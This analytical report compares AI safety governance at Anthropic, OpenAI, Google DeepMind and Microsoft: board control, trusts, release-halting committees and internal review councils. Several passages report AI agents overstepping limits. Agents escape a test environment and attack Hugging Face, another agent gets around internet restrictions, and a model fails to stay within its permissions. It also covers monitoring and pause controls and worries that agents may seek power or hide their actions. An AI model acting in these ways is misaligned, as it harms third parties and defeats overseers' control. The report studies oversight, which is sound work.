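Anthropic's board had seven seats when the company listed. The trustees fill four of them with their Class T share, and stockholders elect the other three at the annual meeting. Suppose stockholders can cast 1,000 votes, 501 from the Class F share and 499 from Class A stock. If every Class A holder opposes the founders' candidates, those candidates still win all three seats by 501 votes to 499.

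The real margin would be wider because the founders also own ordinary shares. The seven founders' holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes Anthropic telling investors that they cannot swing an election "regardless of how they vote".

Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to cast the 501 votes, so any four founders can direct them. If the founders split three to three with one abstention, there is no majority, and the Class F votes generally follow how Class A holders voted. Public investors would therefore decide an outcome mainly when the founders are deeply divided.

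The change also removed the board seat that Anthropic gave its newer investors in 2023, when it created the Trust, to make sure the board heard their views. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report based on an early copy of the filing, describes no such seat after the listing. The founders' vote decides three seats, which are filled by the Amodeis and one director still to be named.

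The founders' Class F share strengthens the people who run Anthropic, and an ethics board is meant to check those people. The share arguably also guards against the same danger as the Trust, that investors will force Anthropic to release models faster than is safe, because stockholders who cannot replace any directors have little power over the company. But investors have sometimes urged caution. Alphabet's shareholders, for example, proposed a committee of directors on societal risk, and the votes of Alphabet's founders helped defeat the proposal. A similar proposal at Anthropic would now fail if its founders opposed it.

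Nasdaq normally requires that only independent directors choose a listed company's board nominees, which excludes executives. It exempts controlled companies, in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic, which is listed on Nasdaq, counts as a controlled company, presumably because of the Class F share. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the exemption lets Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sit on its nominating committee.

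Her seat on the committee gives management a formal role in deciding who the other board candidates are, but she cannot choose the Trust's four directors, because only the Class T share carries the right to elect them. The trustees must also consult the directors and the chief executive about new trustees, so the company's leaders have a say at two points in choosing the people who supervise them.

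### What the trustees cannot do

As NDTV Profit points out, the Trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, a power that only the directors have. If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected to vote him out, or replace those directors with people who would.

The trustees' majority of one on a board of seven works only if they keep all four of their seats filled and the directors they chose agree on the question. If one of the four disagreed, the vote would fail by three to four. If one of their seats were empty, the board could split three to three. Under the charter in force before the listing, Amodei could break most ties, though he would presumably have a conflict of interest in a vote on his own job.

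Each director must use their own judgement in balancing profit against the company's public purpose. The trustees can remove a director who disappoints them, but they cannot order one to vote a particular way. The threat of removal is probably much more useful against a director who ignores safety for years than against one who makes a single bad decision in a hurry.

For the same reason, the Trust has no direct way to stop a model. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the company explicitly states in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. If a trustee learned that Anthropic would release a dangerous model within days, they could warn the directors, and in principle the Trust could replace some of them before the release. But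 safety procedures aren't designed that way, and Anthropic never claimed that the Trust was one. It said in 2023 that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

The trustees' right to advance notice helps a little. According to loops, Anthropic must tell the Trust beforehand if it plans to transfer a sufficiently capable model to someone else or a majority of its shares is about to change hands. This partly solves the problem that broke up Axon's board. However, a right to notice does not let the trustees block a plan, and they would still need the directors to act. Loops also does not list the release of a new model among its examples of events that require notice.

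Through the board, the Trust has more power over some very large decisions than the 50.1% figure suggests. Delaware law generally requires the directors to approve a merger or a charter change before stockholders vote on it. If the four directors elected by the Trust opposed either one, the founders would normally have nothing to vote on. The founders could also use their Class F votes to defeat a merger or charter change that the directors had approved.

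Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, according to KSL, which carried a Reuters report on the filing. This is close to what Alphabet's investors asked for. It also links the Trust to a risk committee, as Schuett and colleagues recommend, because the trustees elect most of the directors and the board draws its committees from the directors.

A committee of directors gets its authority from the whole board and is only as independent as its members, so it is still not an outside check. Trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the company's public description of the Trust does not apply the same condition to the directors they elect. Many companies pay their directors partly in stock, which Anthropic named in 2023 as one of the forces that tie directors to stockholders' interests.

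There is no public record of the Trust changing a decision about a model. In its filing, Anthropic cites times it held back for safety, such as restricting access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually capable at cyberattacks and cyberdefence. It also says it has not developed image and video generators, to save computing power for research and safety. Both may be good decisions, but Anthropic presents them as its own rather than the Trust's. They show how its current managers behave, but the Trust matters most if those managers are replaced or change their minds.

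### How independent the trustees are

The weakest point in the process is how the first trustees were chosen. Anthropic consulted law professors at Yale and Harvard about the design, but its own directors, not a formation committee, picked the people. The directors ran a long search and chose some trustees with serious knowledge of AI risk, and their choices caused nothing like the uproar over Google's council. Still, the trustees they picked, or those trustees' successors, have chosen all the others.

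The rule for successors is much better. Anthropic's trustees have the right to choose their own colleagues, which DeepMind's health reviewers never won because an executive kept the final decision. The trustees must consult the company first, which gives it a real way to influence the choice, especially if the chief executive strongly objects to a candidate, but the public terms do not give him a veto. According to loops, the Trust seems to be a party to a Voting Agreement that Anthropic had not published by early October and that could conceivably limit whom the trustees may elect as directors.

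The rules for removing trustees are less clear. The 2023 paper's advice is firmest on removal, but Anthropic's public descriptions of the Trust contain no rule that limits it to serious misconduct. Trustees serve one-year terms and need each other's votes to stay on. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a form of accountability, since the trustees frequently have to re-evaluate each other. But a trustee who wants to confront the company when the other four do not can lose the seat within a year, without any allegation of misconduct. DeepMind's reviewers had also objected to one-year terms.

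The Trust has lost members quickly, so its one-year terms may matter more than they would if most trustees stayed for a long time. High turnover also makes overseers rely more on what management tells them. A trustee who joined in 2026 has to learn mostly from Anthropic's managers about a company with enormous spending commitments and several new models a year.

As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic has kept its promise that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company. They own no stake in it, and the Class T share would pay them nothing however valuable Anthropic became. Founders, employees and investors, by contrast, all gain when the share price rises, though the founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity. The trustees' lack of a stake does not settle who pays for their work, which is a separate source of dependence.

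The trustees also depend on Anthropic for most of their information. An agreement lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, but the company may refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information. The outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to embed in the company might eventually give the trustees a second source.

| Recommendation | What the Trust has | Grade |
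|---|---|---|
| Make the board a separate legal entity | A purpose trust under Delaware law | Adopted |
| Let a formation committee choose the first members | Anthropic's directors chose them | No public sign |
| Let the board choose later members | Trustees elect them after consulting the company | Adopted |
| Remove members only for cause and by a special majority | One-year terms, with no published rule on removal | No public sign |
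| Include outsiders and protect them from retaliation | Trustees without a financial stake, but no published protection | Adopted in part |
| Use several independent sources | A right to request information and resources from the company | Adopted in part |

### Can stockholders override the Trust?

Since 2023, the most persistent criticism of the Trust has been that stockholders can change it without the trustees' agreement. If this is easy to do, the trustees may avoid decisions that would provoke the stockholders, which could weaken the Trust even if the stockholders never use this power.

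The criticism starts from Anthropic's own disclosures. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make important changes to the Trust. The trustees can agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders can also make a change on its own.

Anthropic calls this last route a "failsafe". It argued in 2023 that the Trust should be hard to undo when the stakes are high, but that nobody is likely to get such a novel structure right the first time. The required supermajority therefore grows as the Trust gains power, since by then the company will have more experience with the structure and less need to correct it. Anthropic's lawyers add that the failsafe protects stockholders against the trustees' actions.

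This is a reasonable argument for having some way to repair the Trust. Trustees could become incompetent or stop caring about its purpose, and since they elect their own successors, the problem could last indefinitely. But the argument does not explain why stockholders should be the ones to repair it. Anthropic built the Trust because stockholders' financial interests can conflict with the public's, yet the failsafe gives those same stockholders the final decision in the most serious conflicts. A court or another neutral party could have judged whether the trustees had failed.

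The weakness is more serious if several large investors can reach the supermajority on their own than if almost everyone with a vote must agree. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the percentages when they described the Trust in 2023. Coverage of the 2026 filing has added little. The Straits Times and NDTV Profit, for instance, report the founders' 50.1% but no figure for a vote to override the Trust.

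Critics have also worried about a clause in the trust agreement that lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce the Trust. It can look like another way for investors to control the trustees, but it probably exists because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees broke its terms. Somebody else needs that right, and Delaware's statute allows for this. The clause should matter only if the trustees violate the agreement, but the people who could then take them to court are Anthropic and its larger stockholders. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the public, whose interests the Trust is supposed to protect.

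In the charter that Anthropic amended in September 2026, loops found no provision that let other stockholders override the Trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the Trust and a supermajority of several other classes agreed. loops concluded that the failsafe must be in the unpublished trust agreement, and thought Anthropic might release that agreement as part of the share sale.

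Anthropic's registration statement, filed on 26 October, gives critics reason to worry about the founders as well as outside investors. Mowshowitz, who read it closely, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The employees would presumably vote through their Class E stock, which carries votes only on certain protections. If Mowshowitz is right, the power to overrule the Trust no longer lies mainly with outside investors, whom the Trust was built to resist. The founders hold part of it, and they include the chief executive and the president, whom the Trust's directors supervise.

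That is worse for independence in one respect, because Dario Amodei and his co-founders could support an override if the Trust tried to remove him. It is better in another, because the founders would have to win over their own staff. Employees might side with the trustees in a dispute about safety, and many could leave in protest. But they also own stock, work for the founders and might be loyal to them. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, employees strongly supported him.

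The Trust kept its right to elect a majority of the board after the listing, and that right does not depend on further milestones. Public investors cannot outvote the Class T share, however much stock they buy, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) also reports. The founders' 50.1% does not extend to the Trust's four seats. According to Libnanews, Class T stock has its own conditions for amendment, so a simple majority of the general vote cannot abolish it.

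The trustees have never publicly removed a director or opposed the company's management, so it is uncertain how they would behave in a serious dispute. It is also impossible to tell from a filing whether the founders would respect a decision they strongly disliked or seek the votes to reverse it.

The balance of power will shift if enough founders leave. A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The Trust would still elect four directors, and ordinary investors would elect the other three. Mowshowitz expects the Trust would then effectively run Anthropic. Until then, if the founders come to regret the Trust's terms, they have time to change them and a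 large share of the votes.

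## Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can hold back a model, a power that Anthropic's trustees, who choose directors, do not have. The committee's members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. How the committee uses this power is less clear, as is whether it could block a release that managers were determined to make. In 2023, the nonprofit's directors took the more drastic step of firing chief executive Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within days.

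### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It said, without giving examples, that he had not been consistently candid with the directors and that this had hindered their work.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman, said in a 2024 podcast that he had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to "the board not being very informed about things". She attributed the dismissal to a pattern of behaviour rather than any single act.

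Some of the complaints came from Altman's executives. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

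Musk's lawyer also alleged that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The lawyer asked an expert on nonprofits to assume this was true, and the expert replied that a board could not accept such conduct (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

In March 2024, however, OpenAI said that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and that his dismissal in November 2023 had not come from concerns about the safety of its products. The dismissal is therefore a poor example of directors stopping something dangerous, and a much better one of how little they can do with a legal power if everyone else refuses to go along.

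The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no investor could outvote them. But most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Their departure would have left the board in control of a company with almost no staff. Altman returned after five days. Piedmont Exedra reports that Tasha McCauley, another director who had voted to dismiss him, resigned after his reinstatement. Toner and Sutskever also left the board. Adam D'Angelo, the fourth director who had voted against Altman, stayed and later joined the SSC.

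Delaying a model is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive. Employees might be annoyed by a delay, but few would quit over a few weeks of extra testing, so the SSC's power is easier to use than the 2023 board's was. But like the 2023 board, the SSC's directors can only object to things they know about.

### How the committee got its powers

The SSC began as a much weaker body that could only make recommendations to the full board. When OpenAI (2024) announced it on 28 May 2024, its four members were Altman, D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Bret Taylor, who chaired the committee and the board. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety practices. Altman was therefore helping to review safety decisions that he and his managers had made.

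In September 2024, OpenAI took Sam Altman off its safety committee (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. According to The Decoder, senior managers would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns. The committee had itself recommended these changes at the end of its review.

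At this point the committee's powers depended only on the board's goodwill. They became harder to remove in October 2025, because OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its restructuring. Both supervise charities, and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general intervened, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation. The main terms appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

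#### The wording on halting a release

Under both sets of terms, the SSC can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, with measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee can therefore act when it decides that the company's tests are wrong or missed something, and managers can't answer its objections just by pointing out that a model passed them.

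The California memorandum also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If the company broke this contract, the nonprofit could remove the company's directors, whom it alone appoints. This is a better remedy than the damages that Schuett and colleagues expected an external board to get.

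On questions of safety and security, the company's own directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests, which directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance against its mission. But the public terms don't define a safety and security issue, so someone has to decide, for instance, whether a shortage of computing power for testing is a safety matter or a budget matter.

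#### The wording on who may sit on both boards

The nonprofit and the company have separate boards, with mostly the same members. Under the California memorandum, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) cannot sit on the company's board, though he may attend all its meetings as an observer. California also required that, within a year, at least one other current nonprofit director serve only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware's version asked for at least two nonprofit directors, including the chair, who do not serve on the company's board.

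These rules allow everyone else to sit on both boards. Those who do must take yearly training on their separate duties to each board, given by outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer. It is a little odd for a company employee to train directors on loyalty to the nonprofit.

In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their appointments with a possible stock market listing in 2027. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, pointed out that both banks are OpenAI customers.

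#### What the attorneys general can enforce

California's attorney general can take a dispute about the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his written consent. He must receive a copy of the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. He must also receive at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to change who controls the company, change the company's mission or reduce the nonprofit's right to appoint directors. He can hire experts to review these changes at the nonprofit's expense. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, and receives notice of significant changes in governance.

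Notice gives the attorneys general time to object or sue, but the published terms don't let either of them veto a change to the SSC's powers or halt a model. The agreements protect the SSC's power to block a release much better than they protect the public if the committee approves every release. If the SSC approved a dangerous model after a careless review, an attorney general would have to argue that the directors had breached their legal duties, probably long after the model's release.

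OpenAI's nonprofit controls the company through a special class of its stock, called Class N. (Anthropic uses the same name for unrelated stock.) The nonprofit could also give up this control if its board decided to give up the OpenAI stock.

### One model's path through the process

OpenAI is supposed to decide on releases, such as that of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, under its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The group advises management, which decides whether to release the model. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can then review that decision and overrule it.

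| Stage | What it decides | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Whether a model crosses a threshold and has sufficient safeguards | Management |
| Management | Whether to release the model, and with which safeguards | The SSC, which can demand more safeguards or halt the release |
| SSC | Whether management's decision stands | Unclear; its authority comes from the nonprofit's full board |

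The last row matters because Altman sits on the nonprofit's board. The board set out the SSC's authority in a written consent of 15 September 2024, which Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish. The board could presumably narrow that authority or replace the committee's members, though it would have to notify California's attorney general first if the change was material. It is unclear from the public terms whether the board could reverse a single decision to halt a model.

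These stages came to matter on the night of 6 August, when OpenAI concluded from its tests of Astra that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at the critical level, the highest in OpenAI's framework, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

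OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating less than four weeks later in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, and over the following days to paying ChatGPT customers and developers. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), only a small group of trusted testers would get the strongest cyber capabilities. Staged release is one of the strategies that Schuett and colleagues wanted an ethics board to write.

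Not For Private Gain found a serious gap in the Preparedness Framework, which contained no safeguards for Critical models because OpenAI planned to add them before any model reached that level. It had not done so when it rated Astra Critical. OpenAI had promised on 18 August to update the framework, but in the meantime it was choosing Astra's safeguards, such as isolated test environments and extra monitoring, as it went along. Those safeguards may have been good, but there was no published standard that the SSC could use to judge them or that outsiders could use to judge the SSC.

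These accounts do not make clear whether the committee approved the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* announces it in the company's name ("we are releasing"). Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says the SSC has the final say on releases such as Astra but does not report a vote on this one. If OpenAI followed its own rules, the committee had the chance to stop Astra and chose not to, but this does not show that it made the decision to release.

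The early stages of the process have also become less stable. In 2026 OpenAI split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. In July it merged its safety work back into research, and its head of safety left. The SSC's members can't run the tests themselves, so a weaker team below them would make their review less effective, even with the same formal powers.

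The Safety Advisory Group also has less legal protection than the SSC. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules. OpenAI can face penalties under the California law if it breaks this framework. But Not For Private Gain notes that the framework leaves out the group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards, as well as the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. These remain only in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote for itself and can rewrite.

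### Who decided in 2026

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, counts it as evidence that OpenAI has complied with this part of the agreements, although the campaign is otherwise very critical of the company.

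This is more than anyone can show for Anthropic's trustees. But Kolter did not name the models, and the quoted testimony leaves out how long the delays lasted and what worried the committee. The lack of pushback may mean that managers fully accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive.

#### The Hugging Face attack and the summer pauses

The most serious safety failure of the year happened before any release, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff made several important decisions in the weeks before, according to Not For Private Gain's timeline, which draws on OpenAI's own reports. On 27 June, they linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the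 agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later.

A committee that reviews only finished models would not have had a chance to intervene. On paper, the SSC's authority also covers safety practices during model development, so it could presumably have required stricter isolation or ordered a pause. But within days, someone would have had to tell its part-time directors about a strange message board or a crashed server and explain why it mattered. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone did. OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the attack.

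OpenAI wrote in August that, after the attack, it had immediately paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and had checked each kind of work before letting it resume. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also paused training for two weeks. OpenAI's largest training run restarted on 28 August.

OpenAI's statement and Fortune's report describe these pauses as the company's decisions and don't attribute them to the SSC. Management probably ordered at least the first one, because someone had to act at once and management controls the computers. The committee may have approved or even insisted on the pauses, but neither account shows that it did.

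The pauses were expensive for OpenAI, which expected its new security controls to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training, according to Fortune. If management chose this on its own, it deserves some credit. But in that case, the pauses don't show whether the SSC could impose one against management's wishes.

OpenAI has also moved some of the power to stop work further down the organization. TechSpot reports that under the company's new controls, monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If nobody can rule out a breach within another 30 minutes, the activity has to pause. In a fast-moving incident, this is much more useful than a committee of directors. The SSC's natural job would be to check that the rule exists, that staff follow it and that managers don't quietly raise the alert threshold.

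#### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

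Nothing in the outline of either event shows whether the SSC or management made the decision. Shelving a release looks like exactly the kind of decision the SSC exists to make, but management could have reached the same conclusion first. OpenAI did not hold back the whole generation of models. Its *Safety* page lists a safety document dated 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series.

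### Paul Christiano joins the committee

In September 2026, six days after Astra's release, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees.

Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he counts as the second director who serves the nonprofit alone. His appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline and clearly satisfies Delaware's wording. It may not satisfy California's, because a "current" director could mean one already in office when OpenAI signed the memorandum in October 2025. On that reading, one of those directors should have left the company's board instead. But the more generous reading serves the same purpose, and an attorney general would have little reason to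 object to a new independent director in place of an existing one.

Christiano also works for the US government, as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation said that in this role he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusals limit only his government work, so he can still vote on OpenAI's models at the SSC. They address the obvious conflict of interest, but they also prevent him from doing some of the government work he was best qualified to do.

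Christiano joined the board even though he thought neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He described these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

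He gave two main reasons. AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people, which could speed up progress so much that safety work falls behind. Developers also train agents to get as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power or hide what they have done. He thought incidents earlier in the year had made the second danger more than theoretical.

Christiano said that his joining the SSC was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He was encouraged by how seriously its other members took these issues, and he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk a lot if it rose to the occasion. He also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC does badly by this standard so far, because outsiders can verify its existence and membership but very little of what it does.

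Christiano's appointment is still striking, because companies seldom give a vote over their products to someone who publicly puts the risk of catastrophe from their industry at 15%. He has technical knowledge of the problem the SSC is supposed to judge, and less reason than most directors to rely on management's explanations. But he has only one vote, and the committee has not published how large a majority it needs to halt a release.

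### The councils that only advise

OpenAI also has two bodies that are closer to the usual idea of an ethics board, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI and the Mission Advisory Council, but neither has the power to make decisions. OpenAI announced the Expert Council in October 2025 as a group of researchers and clinicians who would advise it on how AI affects people's mental health, and said the company would remain responsible for its own decisions.

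The SSC's remit overlaps with the well-being council's. Kolter told the Associated Press that his committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not just existential dangers (Fortune, 2025). According to the article, the committee could stop a badly designed chatbot that harms people's mental health, for example. The experts on the well-being council probably know far more about mental health than the SSC's members do. If they thought a new chatbot was dangerous, they could tell OpenAI, but management or the SSC would have to act on the warning.

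A company can reasonably separate expertise from authority in this way, as long as the experts can reach the people with authority. Schuett and colleagues favour a direct line to the directors, but a direct line to the SSC would be more useful for OpenAI's councils. Without one, management could ask the experts for advice and then withhold it from the only committee that could enforce it.

### Binding power and independence

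The SSC earns a high grade for binding power. Its right to halt a release is in force, the main terms are public, and its chair has testified under oath that the committee has delayed models. It is weaker on independence, although it is more independent than when Altman was a member.

| Recommendation | What the SSC has | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Make decisions binding | Power to require safeguards and halt releases, under agreements with two attorneys general | Adopted |
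| State when the company may override decisions | No published rule on whether the nonprofit's full board can reverse a halt | No public sign |
| Make the board a separate legal entity | A committee of the nonprofit, which is legally separate from the company but shares most of its directors | Adopted in part |
| Include outsiders and protect them from retaliation | No executives, and two members who are not on the company's board, but no published protection | Adopted in part |
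| Remove members only for cause and by a special majority | No published rule on removal | No public sign |

Until Christiano arrived, Kolter was the only member of the SSC who did not also sit on the company's board. If the other three have all stayed, the committee now has five members, and the three on the company's board can still outvote the two who are not. All five must by law consider only the mission when they judge a model's safety. But three of them also help supervise the company's budget, fundraising and plans for a stock market listing. They may find it hard to vote against releasing a model if they have also worked on revenue forecasts that depend on it.

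## Review by employees at Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind and Microsoft mostly rely on committees of their own employees, unlike OpenAI, whose safety committee consists of directors, and Anthropic, whose Trust consists of outsiders. Employee committees are the kind of ethics board that developers have adopted most often. They understand the technology and can see a project long before the public does, but it is much harder to tell whether they have ever stopped a release that management wanted.

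### Why a company would use its own staff

The main argument for an internal board, as Schuett and colleagues point out, is that employees find things out more easily. An outsider who reads a safety report may not know that the team behind it was short of time, or which engineer disagreed with the conclusion, but an employee might hear about both informally from colleagues.

The main arguments against an internal board are that management can dissolve it or punish its members, and that members have to keep working with the people whose project they criticised. Schuett and colleagues add that it is very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. To have any influence, the board needs good relations with management, or with the directors if it wants to oppose management.

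A company can still forbid its engineers from launching a product without the committee's approval, and most engineers will obey. But the executives who made this rule can make exceptions to it.

A company can easily remove this kind of staff if nothing obliges it to keep them, as was the case at Microsoft. In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles but was not a review board. The layoffs were part of 10,000 job cuts, so they were not necessarily a punishment for anything the team had said.

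### Google DeepMind's committees

By 2022, DeepMind had an Institutional Review Committee (IRC) that met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes its members as a rotating group of machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and experts in safety, security and policy. Because the committee mixed professions and met far more than four times a year, it satisfied two of the recommendations that Google's 2019 council was criticised for missing. According to Schuett and colleagues, the committee also oversaw the company's human rights policy.

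Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, who all worked at DeepMind, write that the reviewers regularly suggested changing or slowing down research. They do not name any project that the committee slowed.

#### The AlphaFold release

They do describe one case in detail. AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. In 2020, DeepMind was preparing to enter it in CASP, a scientific assessment in which entrants predict structures that experiments have only recently revealed. The company realised that AlphaFold might do extremely well and began to ask how to publish it and whether anyone could use it to cause harm.

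DeepMind's staff did not know enough about many of these questions, so they consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. The experts convinced DeepMind that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to do harm with proteins, because so many practical obstacles would remain, though future systems would need their own assessment. Many of the experts argued strongly for free and wide access.

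DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but the experts persuaded it to publish them and advised it on how to show which parts of a structure scientists could trust. They also urged DeepMind to help underfunded fields, such as research on neglected tropical diseases.

The IRC then endorsed several releases, including two papers in *Nature*, the system's code and a free database that later grew to more than 200 million structures. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told TIME the assessment had found that the benefits far outweighed any risks.

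This is good evidence that review can improve a release, and such evidence is rare for internal boards. But outsiders proposed the best-documented change, and it made the release larger. DeepMind and many of the experts wanted to publish AlphaFold. The case provides little evidence about whether the committee could delay a chatbot that Google expected to make money from and that a competitor was about to match.

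#### The two councils

Google DeepMind now calls its main review group the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). The company's web page *Responsibility & Safety* describes the RSC as longstanding and gives it almost the same job as the IRC, so it is probably the IRC renamed or its direct successor. *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024), a set of slides by the company's head of product policy, also describes the RSC as the group that evaluates research, projects and collaborations.

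The council's co-chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. A council with such a senior chair can probably get its advice followed more easily than a committee of researchers could. Candelon and colleagues wanted a senior executive to chair a company's review board for much the same reason. However, Ibrahim also helps run the business that the council reviews, so she has to weigh any delay that would hurt the company's plans against goals she is responsible for.

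Google DeepMind also has an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg. It recommends ways to reduce extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most kinds of work, and it works closely with the RSC. Legg has worried about these risks for longer than almost anyone in the industry, but he is also the company's chief AGI scientist. There seems to be no public case of either council stopping or delaying a model.

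#### Who approves a model

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out Google's rules for its most dangerous models. Version 3.1, published in April, was the latest listed on Google DeepMind's website in July. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google added no safeguards. One level is the ability to give people with few resources substantial help with a biological or chemical attack.

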